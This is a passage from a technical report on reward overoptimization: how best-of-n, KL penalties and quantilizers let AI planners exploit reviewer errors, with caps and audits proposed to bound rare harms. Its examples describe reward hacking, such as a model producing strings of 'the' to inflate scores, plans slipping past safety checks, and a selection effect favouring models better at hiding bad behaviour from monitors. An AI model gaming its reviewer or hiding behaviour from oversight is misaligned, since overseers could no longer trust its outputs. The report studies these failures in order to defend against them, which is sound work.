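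The proof shows that such planners exist, but not that training would produce one. The researchers acknowledge that the result depends on how training proceeds, and that a penalty might allow both KL divergence and true value to grow. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on KL divergence. To exploit a larger and rarer error without exceeding the cap, the planner has to reduce KL divergence elsewhere, by exploiting errors less often or by giving up improvements in quality. Once errors account for most of the score, the planner loses little approval by giving up quality.

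The researchers demonstrated the effect by training a small language model, Pythia 1B. They used a reward model to represent true value and added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. They set a KL target of 0.5. At first the model wrote fairly normal text with a few extra uses of "the". Later it wrote long strings made up almost entirely of that word, and its score passed a billion. The researchers chose the bonus to cause this kind of failure, and they note that limiting the size of the reward would have prevented it.

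This problem also arises with measures other than KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for a planner that picks at random among plans above a score threshold. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, the average true value returns to its starting point as the threshold rises. They also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 candidates. True value kept rising when the errors were normal. In five of six settings with heavy-tailed errors of finite variance, it peaked at about 100 to 1,000 candidates and then declined. True values varied twice as much as errors in these simulations, so the reviewer's scores would have seemed quite accurate on ordinary plans.

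#### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores from two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 strings of random tokens (the pieces of text a language model works with), and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed for Pythia on random strings and for Starling on the written texts. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random strings had a light or heavy tail.

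Sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so the researchers also searched directly for text that Starling would score highly. The best text they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require over 13 nats of KL divergence, yet it would raise the average score by less than 0.03. A planner could raise the average far more with the same KL divergence by choosing its better ordinary answers.

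This is moderately reassuring, but it covers only two fairly small models, and nobody could search all possible texts. The researchers also measured scores rather than errors, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. Other reviewers' errors may have heavier tails. For example, if the approval score included a plan's predicted profit, one misplaced decimal point could produce an enormous error.

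### One absurd score among a million sentences

The way a search uses scores matters as much as how far it moves from the reference distribution. For example, suppose a model is equally likely to write any of 1,000,001 sentences. A million of them are ordinary, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100. The other is nonsense that the reviewer mistakenly scores at 100,000.

If the model picks at random from sentences that score above 99, about 10,000 ordinary sentences qualify along with the nonsense, so it picks the nonsense about one time in 10,000. The size of the scoring mistake doesn't affect these odds, because the nonsense would also have qualified with a score of 101.

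When a model instead trades score against a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each sentence's reference probability by e^(score/β) and then rescales the results to add up to one. With β = 1, the probability of the nonsense is multiplied by e^100,000 before rescaling, so the model writes almost nothing else. Without the nonsense, the same penalty would give an average score of about 99, an improvement a developer might want.

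A stronger penalty doesn't help much, because any β large enough to make the nonsense rare also removes any useful improvement. The developer would need a β of about 21,700 to keep the nonsense down to one time in 10,000. The ordinary sentences would then average 50.04, compared with 50 without selection.

The top-1% cut has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. If the developer instead allowed any policy with a KL divergence of up to 4.6 nats, the one with the highest average score would choose the nonsense about 38% of the time. The same KL divergence can therefore lead to very different results.

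Limiting the scores can solve the problem here. If the reviewer treats every score above 100 as 100, the policy with β = 1 picks the nonsense only about one time in 10,000, just as the cut does. But Kwa and colleagues warn that such limits can cause trouble when large differences are real. A trading system with capped rewards would get the same score for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

Best-of-n also uses only the ranking, so the best of 100 sentences is the nonsense about one time in 10,000. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a class of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones, the winner's average score can grow no faster than a power of log n. Best-of-n therefore can't get unlimited approval from almost no selection. But this bound applies to the approval score, and true value can still fall back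 to the average, as in the simulations with heavy-tailed errors.

### When errors depend on the plan

The findings about real reward models are puzzling because independent, light-tailed errors shouldn't cause overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues clearly observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true value are not independent. Text that exploits a reward model's errors may also have features that people dislike. They add that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

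Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample showing that it is not enough for the reviewer to be right on average about plans of every quality. In their example, true value follows a standard normal distribution. The reviewer scores plans perfectly if their value is above 1 or below −1, and its scores for the plans in between have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. Its errors are therefore light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

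Now suppose the company accepts only plans that score above some mark. With a mark of 1, the accepted plans have an average true value of 0.74. With a mark of 3, the average is only 0.34, because truly excellent plans are rare and mediocre plans with lucky scores outnumber them. (The paper says that the average tends to zero as the mark rises without limit. In fact it tends to 1, the highest value at which the reviewer makes errors.)

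The results can be worse if the errors are largest for the worst plans. Gui and colleagues prove that even normally distributed errors can then lead the search to select the worst plans. This happens because doubling the spread of errors increases the chance of an extreme score far more than adding a few points of real quality. In their simulations, true values ranged from about −1.7 to 1.7 with an average of zero, and under hard enough search the selected plan's true value should approach −1.7. Even a reviewer who ranked plans with 83% accuracy could cause true value to fall in these simulations.

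For answers that are simply right or wrong, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the fall begins. Suppose right answers have scores with mean μ_R and standard deviation σ_R, and wrong answers have scores with a lower mean, μ_W, but a larger standard deviation, σ_W. With few drafts, the higher mean matters more, so right answers tend to win. With many drafts, the wider spread matters more. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly:

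n = exp[ (μ_R − μ_W)² / (2(σ_W − σ_R)²) ]

If right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones and have a standard deviation of 1, the turning point is about 3,000 drafts when wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, and about 7 drafts when they have a standard deviation of 1.5. The formula is only a rough guide because it leaves out how common each kind of answer is, but it shows that a modest difference in spread can greatly change the turning point.

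Tests of real reward models suggest that such falls can happen but usually don't. Gui and colleagues had a language model write 256 answers to each problem in two maths sets, then tested four reward models on them. When the reward models saw both question and answer, none of the eight combinations of reward model and problem set showed a statistically clear fall in accuracy. When they saw only the answer, one did. With the Tulu reward model, accuracy on the harder set peaked at 4 answers instead of 64, then dropped 6 percentage points by 256.

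The clear fall disappeared when the researchers masked the question but kept the usual format, so the missing question was apparently not the whole cause. The unfamiliar format may have done more damage, which fits the idea that errors grow outside a reviewer's experience. In a wider set of public data covering several subjects, the clear failures were rare and all involved writing code.

### Coverage and average error

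Few companies will know the exact distribution of their reviewer's errors. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that the company knows the average size of the errors on ordinary drafts and how often the planner writes good plans.

They compare the planner with an ideal one. The coverage coefficient, C, is the average density ratio of the ideal planner's plans, with the real planner's drafts as the reference distribution. If the ideal planner wrote only plans from the best tenth of the real planner's drafts, C would be 10. The reviewer's typical error, ε, is the square root of its average squared error on unselected drafts. For true values between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, best-of-n falls short of the ideal planner by at most about:

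C/n + ε√n

The first term shrinks as the planner writes more drafts, because at least one of them is more likely to be good. The second term grows because best-of-n can make any plan up to n times as likely, and so can multiply the average squared error by up to n.

Suppose C is 10 and ε is 0.01:

| Drafts (n) | Too few good drafts (C/n) | Reviewer's errors (ε√n) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
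| 64 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 160 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The guarantee is best at about 160 drafts. If the reviewer's typical error were ten times smaller, the best number would be only about 4.6 times larger. A planner that rarely writes good plans (a larger C) needs more drafts, which exposes it to more of the reviewer's errors.

This is a worst case. A reviewer with independent, normally distributed errors could have the same ε, and more search would do no harm. But Huang and colleagues prove that for some planners and reviewers, the loss grows roughly in proportion to ε√n.

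A reviewer's errors are most dangerous when they are concentrated in a few plans. For example, a reviewer might judge every plan perfectly, except that it gives the top score to one worthless draft in 10,000. Its typical error is only 0.01. It would pick a worthless draft less than 1% of the time when choosing from 64 drafts, but 63% of the time when choosing from 10,000. A reviewer that is off by 0.01 on every plan has the same typical error, but its errors would hardly matter, so the typical error can't be used to tell the two reviewers apart.

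Best-of-n uses one number, n, both to find good plans and to limit exposure to errors. Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, which separates the two. It draws n candidates, sets a score threshold, and picks one of the candidates above it, favouring those further above. A separate setting controls how strongly it favours high scores, so the guarantee no longer gets worse as n grows. In one test on school maths problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell, while the new method avoided the fall. Choosing the ideal setting still requires C and ε, which a company may not know.

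### Choosing the best plan that passes a safety check

A company might try to avoid harmful plans by running a safety check first and choosing the highest-scoring plan that passes. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how this can select for the safety check's mistakes. The check removes the unsafe plans it recognizes, so any unsafe plans that remain are ones it missed. If those plans tend to get very high approval scores, choosing the highest score will favour them.

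In one simulation, 39% of drafts were safe and passed the check, 1% were unsafe but passed, and 60% were unsafe and failed. The true value was 0.8 for safe drafts and 0.2 for unsafe drafts that passed, but errors in the approval scores were five times as large for the unsafe ones. With one draft, about 2.3% of the plans that passed were unsafe. With 8,192 drafts, 99.96% of the selected plans were unsafe, and the average true value had fallen from 0.79 to 0.20. When the errors were equally large for safe and unsafe drafts, the unsafe share fell to zero by 32 drafts.

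The effect was much smaller with real language models. The researchers took 714 requests from test sets that check whether models give harmful answers. A language model wrote 256 answers to each request, a safety model filtered them, and a reward model picked the highest-scoring answer that passed. A separate classifier then judged whether that answer was unsafe.

| Reward model | Unsafe share, n = 1 | Unsafe share, n = 256 |
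|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% |

Picking at random from the answers that passed the safety check didn't produce the increase in unsafe choices seen with Beaver, so the reward model's ranking caused it. With 256 answers, 1.6% of choices were unsafe because no safe answer had passed, while 11.7% of choices with Beaver were unsafe because an unsafe answer outscored the safe ones. The second figure was 5.3% for Skywork, which ranked the same answers after the same safety check. With a different safety model, Beaver's increase was smaller, from 12.1% to 14.8%.

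Wachi and colleagues didn't test selection by approval alone, so we can't tell from their results how much the safety check helped. It presumably helped a good deal when the search was light, since 61% of all drafts in the simulation were unsafe, compared with 2.5% of those that would pass the check. But once the planner has searched only among plans that pass the check, running it again can't catch anything, whereas it might still catch a harmful plan selected by approval alone.

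If the logistics company's safety check covered only each plan's summary, it would reject plans with obviously reckless schedules but pass the tanker plan, which would then be chosen because it costs the least. A check that covered the route could reject the tanker plan, no matter how high its approval score.

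## Does a cap on selection bound the chance that a harmful plan is chosen?

A cap on the number of drafts limits how often a harmful plan is chosen, even if the reviewer can't recognize the harm. If the planner chooses from 100 drafts, selection can make any kind of harm at most 100 times as likely as it is in a single draft. Caps on KL divergence or chi-squared divergence, set at the values for this same search, give much weaker protection against rare harm. All of these limits depend on how often a single draft is harmful, which is very hard to measure.

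### The quantilizer bound

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proved the basic result in *Quantilizers* (2016). Suppose a fraction p of all reference plans are harmful. The chance that a quantilizer limited to the top fraction q picks a harmful one is:

P(harmful plan chosen) = P(plan is harmful and in the top fraction) / q ≤ p/q

The inequality holds because the harmful plans in the top fraction can't outnumber all the harmful plans. The two sides are equal when every harmful plan is in the top fraction, as the tanker plan is. If the logistics planner picks from its top 1%, it chooses the tanker plan one time in 10,000 instead of one in a million.

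A common plan may straddle the cutoff, with only part of its probability inside the top fraction q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the bound still holds in this case. The quantilizer gives such a plan only the probability left over after the higher-ranked plans have received theirs, which is at most 1/q times the plan's original probability.

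The same argument works for harms of different sizes. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, explains that picking from the top 10% of actions causes at most 10 times the expected harm of picking from the reference distribution, and picking from the top 1% causes at most 100 times.

The bound doesn't depend on the approval score, so it holds however badly the reviewer misjudges plans. The company doesn't need to know which plans are harmful, either. Taylor also proved that a quantilizer is the best choice for a company that doesn't know this. If a rule made any plan more than 1/q times as likely, it would break the bound in the case where all the harm came from that plan. A safe rule must therefore cap every plan's density ratio at 1/q, and under that cap, raising the highest-scoring plans to the limit gives the most approval.

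Best-of-n has a similar bound. The winner can be harmful only if at least one of the n drafts is, so:

P(harmful plan chosen) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ n × p

With 100 drafts and a base harm rate of one in a million, this is again one in 10,000. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) uses the same expression, 1 − (1 − p)^n, for the chance that best-of-n picks an answer from a target set. Search is as likely to find a rare harmful plan as an equally rare excellent one if both get the top score.

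### One search under three caps

A company may not know how its planner searched, especially if the selection took place in training. It could then cap a measure of how far the planner's output has moved from the reference distribution. If it sets the cap at the value for best-of-100, the maximum is a density ratio of 100, a chi-squared divergence of 49.3, or a KL divergence of 3.6 nats, depending on the measure.

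To find how likely a harmful plan can be under each cap, we can sort all plans into two groups, harmful and harmless. The data processing inequality, which Mroueh used for best-of-n, implies that this sorting can't increase any of these divergences. So the divergence between the groups' probabilities after selection and their probabilities before it must also be within the cap. Let s be the probability of a harmful plan after selection.

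The density ratio gives s ≤ 100p, or one in 10,000.

For chi-squared, the divergence between the two groups is (s − p)² / (p(1 − p)). Setting this to at most 49.3 gives:

s ≤ p + √(49.3 × p(1 − p)) ≈ 0.7%

For KL divergence, the condition is:

s × log(s/p) + (1 − s) × log[(1 − s)/(1 − p)] ≤ 3.6

We have to solve this numerically, and the answer is about 31%. A simpler bound gives nearly the same answer. If K is the KL cap, s is at most (K + log 2) / log(1/p), which is (3.6 + 0.7)/13.8, or about 31%.

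| Cap | Value for best-of-100 | Most harm allowed | Most harm allowed if the base rate is ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 100 | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Chi-squared | 49.3 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| KL divergence | 3.6 nats | 31% | 26% |

The chi-squared and KL limits are exact, because a planner could write the tanker plan with the probability each limit allows and otherwise draft as usual. If the planner instead compares 100 independent drafts, its harm rate is at most one in 10,000, even though its KL divergence is 3.6 nats. The chi-squared and KL limits are weaker, but they matter when the company knows only the divergence.

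### Why KL divergence allows so much harm

A planner that writes the tanker plan 31% of the time has made it about 300,000 times as likely. To calculate the plan's contribution to KL divergence, we multiply the logarithm of that ratio, 12.6 nats, by the plan's probability of 0.31, which gives 3.9 nats. The other plans have become slightly less likely, which subtracts about 0.25 nats and brings the total within the cap.

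Chi-squared averages the ratio itself, so the same planner would have a chi-squared divergence of about 94,000, far above the cap of 49.3. Caps on Mroueh's Rényi divergences limit the chance that a harmful plan is chosen more tightly as the order rises. With caps set at the values for best-of-100, order 2 limits that chance to 0.7%, the same as chi-squared, while order 5 limits it to 0.05% and order 10 to 0.02%.

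The company could set a lower KL cap, but guaranteeing a harm rate of at most one in 10,000 would require a cap of 0.00036 nats. If approval scores are normally distributed, Russo and Zou's bound implies that this cap limits the gain in average score to at most 0.03 standard deviations. Best-of-100 gives the same guarantee and raises the average score by 2.5 standard deviations. A chi-squared cap with the same guarantee would have to be about 0.01, which limits the gain to at most 0.1 standard deviations.

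The company can also cap a planner's density ratio after training. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* describes an approximate way to do this, called rejection sampling. The company draws a plan from the reference distribution, calculates how many times more likely training has made it, and divides that ratio by a cap M. It accepts the plan with probability equal to the result, or always if the result is above 1.

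When M is 100, the planner that writes the tanker plan 31% of the time has it chosen far less often, and tanker plans make up about 0.014% of accepted plans. Training has made an ordinary plan 0.69 times as likely as before, so the company accepts it 0.69% of the time. The company always accepts a tanker plan, but only one reference draft in a million is a tanker plan.

#### The case for chi-squared

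Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalizing chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence in training. They start from a proxy whose correlation with true value is r under the reference distribution. If we measure gains in standard deviations, they prove that:

gain in true value ≥ (1/r) × [gain in approval − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared)]

Suppose r is 0.9 and approval scores are normally distributed. The formula then guarantees a gain in true value of at least 0.6 standard deviations with best-of-4 and 0.7 with best-of-16, but with best-of-64 it no longer rules out a loss. The true gain may be much larger. Laidlaw and colleagues note that they can't promise an improvement in every case, though a developer can calculate the right-hand side and check whether it is above zero.

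They tested the idea by training AI systems in five settings, including a traffic simulator, a simulated diabetes patient and a language model. Chi-squared penalties usually did as well as KL penalties or better, though a KL penalty gave the best result in a pandemic simulator. For the language model, the median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty, compared with 16.37 before training and 9.16 with no penalty. The difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation among the KL runs.

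The choice of what to penalize often mattered more. In the diabetes simulator, a system could take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range by changing each insulin dose only slightly. Penalizing changes to individual actions therefore achieved nothing, while penalizing changes in the situations the system reached worked well with either divergence. For a delivery plan, this suggests measuring selection over the whole plan and its consequences.

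The theorem and the experiments concern average reward, so they don't show how either penalty affects one-in-a-million harms. The worst-case limits above give a stronger reason to prefer chi-squared for limiting such harms, but they also give a reason to prefer a density-ratio cap to both penalties.

### What each extra bit does

Doubling the number of drafts adds one bit to log₂ n. In the worst case, where the harmful plan always gets the top score, it also doubles the chance of harm while that chance is small.

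| Drafts (n) | log₂ n (bits) | Worst-case chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 16.6 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 19.9 | 63% |
| 5 million | 22.3 | 99.3% |

The tanker plan has 19.9 bits of approval, so a search of that size will probably find it.

The chance of harm grows more slowly when harmful plans are less concentrated at the top of the approval ranking. If they were spread evenly over the top 10% of approval scores, best-of-n could make them at most 10 times as likely, however many drafts the planner wrote. If they scored no higher or lower than other plans, selection wouldn't change their frequency. The chance of harm keeps doubling only if the flaw that makes a plan harmful also puts it at the very top of the ranking.

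The average true value of the winning plan can rise while this happens. Suppose the true values of the harmless plans are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reviewer ranks these plans perfectly. The tanker plan has a true value of −50 and wins whenever it is among the drafts. The winner's average true value is 2.5 with 100 drafts and 3.3 with 10,000, so the company appears to have gained from the extra search, but the harm is about 100 times as likely. With 100,000 drafts, the average falls below zero.

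In practice, the company would see even less, because it can study only a limited number of winners. If it studied 100 winners from searches of 10,000 drafts, there would be a 37% chance that none was the tanker plan. In that case, it would estimate the average at about 3.9 and might well decide to search harder.

### A thousand decisions a year

One chance in 10,000 may be acceptable for a single plan. But if the company approves 1,000 plans a year, each the best of 100 drafts, the limits add up:

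1,000 decisions × 100 drafts × 1 in 1,000,000 = 10% a year

The exact figure is slightly lower, 9.5%, if the decisions are independent and the harmful plan always wins. Over ten years, the chance is 63%. Without selection, it would be 0.1% a year. To keep the chance to 1% a year, the company would have to limit the planner to 10 drafts per decision.

The other caps would allow seriously harmful plans to be chosen regularly, about seven a year under the chi-squared cap and about 300 under the KL cap.

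The sum is a valid upper limit even when the decisions aren't independent, as long as each harm comes from a single decision. If a harm requires a particular combination of choices, the ratios multiply, as they do when a planner selects at every step. A top-1% rule applied to two decisions could make a harmful pair of choices 10,000 times as likely. MIRI notes that Taylor's paper shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, which are a setting of this kind.

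### Measuring the base harm rate

So far we have assumed a base harm rate of one in a million. To support that figure with 95% confidence, the company would have to examine about three million reference drafts and find no harmful ones. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no harmful plan in N independent drafts is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when N is about 3/p. So if none of N drafts is harmful, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/N.

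| Harmless drafts examined | 95% limit on base harm rate | Limit for best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

If each careful examination took an hour, three million would take one person about 1,500 years of full-time work. The company might need to start again after upgrading the planner or changing the request.

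Examining only the winning plans would take less work. To show that best-of-100 submits a harmful plan at most one time in 10,000, the company would have to examine about 30,000 winners and find none harmful. The planner would still have to write three million drafts, but people would examine only 1% of them. But the result would apply only to that number of drafts and that reviewer, whereas a base harm rate gives a limit for any number of drafts and any way of scoring them.

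Both methods fail if the examiner has the same blind spot as the reviewer. Reviewers who see only the summary could approve three million tanker plans and report that all of them were harmless. If an examiner notices only one in a hundred harmful plans, the company needs 100 times as many drafts for the same confidence, and if the examiner never notices any, no sample is large enough. The company therefore needs an examiner with better information, such as the full route or a record of what happened after people carried out the plan. But if it can check the route of every submitted plan, it could reject the tanker plan directly and would depend much less on the cap.

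### When ordinary plans are already harmful

A cap limits how much selection can multiply the probability of harm, so it can't help if the planner's ordinary output is dangerous. If one draft in ten is harmful, the worst-case limit, n × p, reaches 100% at ten drafts. Even a planner that submits its only draft would cause harm 10% of the time. Training on past approvals can cause this problem, because any harm that the training makes common becomes part of the reference distribution.

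MIRI gives the example of an AI system that could reduce cancer rates by giving people some other fatal illness. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose this strategy if it is very rare in the reference distribution. Taylor suggested basing the distribution on how likely a person is to take each action. A language model's drafts may resemble human plans, but a good human safety record is evidence about the planner's safety only if the model's rare drafts resemble people's rare plans, and these rare cases are the hardest to compare.

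MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. The harms and benefits of such actions may roughly cancel out when nobody selects among them, but selection can multiply the harm without preserving the benefit.

Carey makes this precise by splitting a plan's true value into the part that the score captures and a remainder that it misses. Suppose this remainder averages zero over reference plans and can never be above 1. In the worst case, it is −99 for the top 1% of plans by score and +1 for the rest, so a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% would always lose 99 points. Without an upper limit on the remainder, the loss could be arbitrarily large. Carey shows that in that case only imitating the reference distribution, with no selection, has any guarantee.

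The limit on the *probability* of harm avoids this problem because a plan either causes the harm or doesn't, so good plans can't offset bad ones. This is a good reason for the company to track serious harms separately instead of relying on average true value.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: getting a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. Each task had a flawed goal, and he trained the quantilizers to imitate the human attempts that scored highest on it. In all three tasks, they did better on the true goal than systems trained to maximize the flawed one. They clearly outperformed imitation of all the human attempts only in the hopping task, when they imitated the top 1%. They did somewhat worse than it at driving and pinball, although pinball was the only task in which Taylor's guarantee applied.

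These experiments had few runs and didn't measure rare harms. They also show that, in practice, a trained system only approximates the top fraction it should imitate, so the 1/q limit may not hold for it. One participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Drawing many drafts and picking one at random from the best avoids the need for training.

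### A quantilizer as an optimizer with limited output

*Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output*, an Alignment Forum post by the user itaibn0 (dated 16 November 2021 on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page), argues that quantilizers are nothing new. It claims that a quantilizer with fraction q performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits, or 6.6 bits for the top 1%. MIRI researchers had already considered making AI safe by restricting its inputs and outputs and generally found this unsatisfactory, so the post concludes that quantilizers are a failure too.

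The argument has to show that each system can match the other. Suppose the optimizer's best strategy takes k bits to write down. If the quantilizer's reference distribution consists of random bit strings, about one string in 2^k begins with that strategy. A quantilizer with q of about 1/2^k must then pick something at least as good.

Conversely, suppose we want the optimizer to match a quantilizer with q = 1/2^k. A standard computer program can generate a fixed list of random-looking strategies. If the list is a few times longer than 2^k, at least one entry will almost certainly be in the top 1/2^k, and the optimizer can give that entry's position in about k bits. Whoever carries out the strategy can run the same program and look it up.

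Both halves depend on how strategies are encoded. A short strategy must appear in random strings about as often as its length suggests, which requires that the rest of the string after it doesn't interfere. The world must also contain something, such as a computer, that can turn a short description into a full strategy. Even then, the two systems match only up to a constant number of bits. The post describes this constant as reasonably sized, but 10 extra bits change q by a factor of about 1,000. The equivalence could therefore be too loose to be useful for a planner limited to 6.6 bits.

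Defenders of quantilizers reply that the outcome depends on the reference distribution. Nearly all random commands to a coffee-making robot would leave it twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer would need an extremely small q to get any coffee. But if people operate the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time, a quantilizer that picks from the top 25% of their attempts would do better than they do. One can still describe it as an optimizer with two bits of output, but it uses those bits only to choose among things people might do.

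The same distinction applies to delivery plans. If the planner started from random letters, selecting a harmful plan might take no more bits than selecting a good one, so a cap large enough to allow good plans would also allow harmful ones. If the baseline is a competent planner's drafts, a good plan takes a few bits and the tanker plan takes about 20, so a cap of 6.6 bits can allow the good plan and still make the tanker plan unlikely. The equivalence is a good reason not to treat a small number of bits as safe in itself, but it doesn't refute Taylor's bound, which takes the base harm rate as given.

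## Can a cap be set and enforced for plan review, and what does it cost?

A company can enforce a cap on selection if it runs the planner itself and logs every draft. It can calculate the cap from the risk it is willing to take, but only after examining many drafts. The cap reduces the chance of success only slightly on tasks where good plans are common, but a tight cap makes success very unlikely if only one draft in many thousands would solve the problem.

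### What a selection budget needs

A cap on drafts limits rare harms far more tightly than a cap on KL divergence, so it makes sense to count the budget in drafts. The company needs:

- a fixed reference planner, with the same model, request, settings and tools each time, because the base harm rate applies only to that combination
- a log of every draft and every submission, including the drafts that the planner discards
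- a rule for how much to charge when the reviewer gives feedback
- a limit that follows from the harm the company will tolerate
- a stopping rule that nobody relaxes when the drafts are disappointing

Here is an invented case. The logistics company uses its planner for 20 large contracts a year. It will accept at most a 5% chance per year of approving a plan with a serious hidden harm. Examiners who could see the full routes have checked 30,000 reference drafts and found no harmful ones, so the company is 95% confident that the base harm rate is at most one in 10,000. The limit is then:

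drafts per plan = tolerated chance per year / (plans per year × base harm rate) = 0.05 / (20 × 0.0001) = 25

The budget depends heavily on the size of this audit. For every 1,200 harmless drafts the examiners check, the company can allow one more draft per plan. If they had checked only 1,000, the company couldn't justify using even the planner's first draft.

The company could also treat the limit as 500 drafts a year and use more of them on difficult contracts. The chance of approving a harmful plan would still be at most 5%, because it can't be higher than the expected number of harmful drafts.

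### Charging for feedback

A fresh draft uses one unit of the budget. A redraft may use more, because the planner may have learned what the reviewer overlooks. We can find a safe number of units for a redraft by comparing the real reviewer with one who reveals nothing.

If a reviewer refused every first submission without reading it, the planner would write harmful redrafts at least as often as it does for the real reviewer, who refuses only some first submissions. A redraft after a plain refusal therefore counts as one unit toward the cap, as long as the company has also audited redrafts that follow automatic refusals.

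Suppose the reviewer explains each refusal by picking one of eight standard reasons. This time the imaginary reviewer refuses everything and picks a reason at random, which matches the real reviewer's choice one time in eight. A harmful redraft is therefore at most eight times as likely with the real reason as with a random one, so each redraft counts as eight units. After two such reasons, each redraft counts as 64.

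These are worst-case figures, and most feedback probably improves plans without making harm more likely. But the company can't tell in advance which feedback is safe. A free-form comment could easily contain 100 bits, which would multiply the worst-case figure by 2¹⁰⁰. A company that wants this guarantee therefore has to keep its list of reasons short.

The table shows the account for one contract with a limit of 25.

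| Event | Drafts written | Units per draft | Total charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner writes eight drafts and submits the best | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| The reviewer refuses it and picks a reason; the planner writes two redrafts and submits the better one | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| **Total** | **10** | | **24** |

If the reviewer refuses again, the planner has to stop, because only one unit is left and another redraft would use at least eight. The company can still approve any of the ten existing drafts, since approving one uses no more units. Otherwise it can give the job to a person.

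### Where an operator could undercount

An operator who counted submissions would record two for this contract instead of 24 units, and one who counted drafts would record ten. The total would also be too low if someone closed the job and reopened it under a new number, or if the planner compared several routes in its reasoning but the log included only the one it wrote up. The planner should start each job with no memory of earlier contracts, because otherwise the reviewer's past approvals count as feedback too.

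Training can hide selection in the reference planner. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) describes how to train a model to imitate its own best-of-n winners. The developer draws n responses to each request, ranks them, and trains the model on the best and worst. Training only on the winners hardly improved the model. If the logistics company trained its planner to imitate best-of-8 perfectly, a budget of 25 drafts would allow as much selection as 200 drafts from the original planner. The yearly limit on harm would rise from 5% to 40%, but the log would look the same. The company would have to audit the new planner to get a valid limit again.

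Choosing between versions of a planner is another form of selection. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, says that developers who choose a version of a model partly because it sets off a safety monitor less often might accidentally choose one that is better at hiding bad behaviour. The paper expects this effect to be minor in practice. In the worst case, if a company picks the version with the highest approval out of eight, that version could be eight times as likely as the average one to write a harmful plan.

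The company can use approval scores to check whether its log is plausible. If the planner submits the best of eight drafts, its first submissions should average 3.9 bits of optimization, measured against the audited drafts. The average over 20 contracts will normally be within about 0.8 bits of that figure. An average of 8 bits would match picking the best of about 140 drafts. The extra selection could come from unlogged drafts, training or hidden reasoning. The planner could also have become better at planning, so a high average is a reason to investigate, not proof of cheating.

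### Choosing the limit from measured value

A limit based on harm doesn't show how many drafts give the best plans on average. If true value peaks at 12 drafts, a company that uses all 25 wastes money and gets worse plans. The number of comparisons behind the reviewer's scores gives a rough idea of how much search those scores can support, but measuring true value directly is better.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose a method called HedgeTune for finding the best setting. For best-of-n, it works as follows:

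1. Collect a set of plans with both an approval score and a true value for each.
2. Replace each approval score with its rank u, between 0 and 1.
3. Find the n at which a little more search would neither raise nor lower the average true value.
4. Round n to the nearest whole number.

The calculation uses the density of the winner's rank, n × u^(n−1). If v(u) is the true value of plans with rank u, the average true value of the winner is the integral of v(u) × n × u^(n−1). Its slope with respect to n is zero when:

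∫ v(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1

In the researchers' illustration, the true value v(u) is proportional to u¹² × (1 − u), so it rises with approval for most of the range and then drops sharply near the top. The average true value is 0.19 with one draft, peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13 drafts, and falls to 0.32 with 80.

Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that, for best-of-n and similar methods, the average true value has at most one turning point, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem holds if v(u) rises and then falls only once, as in their illustration, but they state it for any true value within fixed limits, which is too strong.

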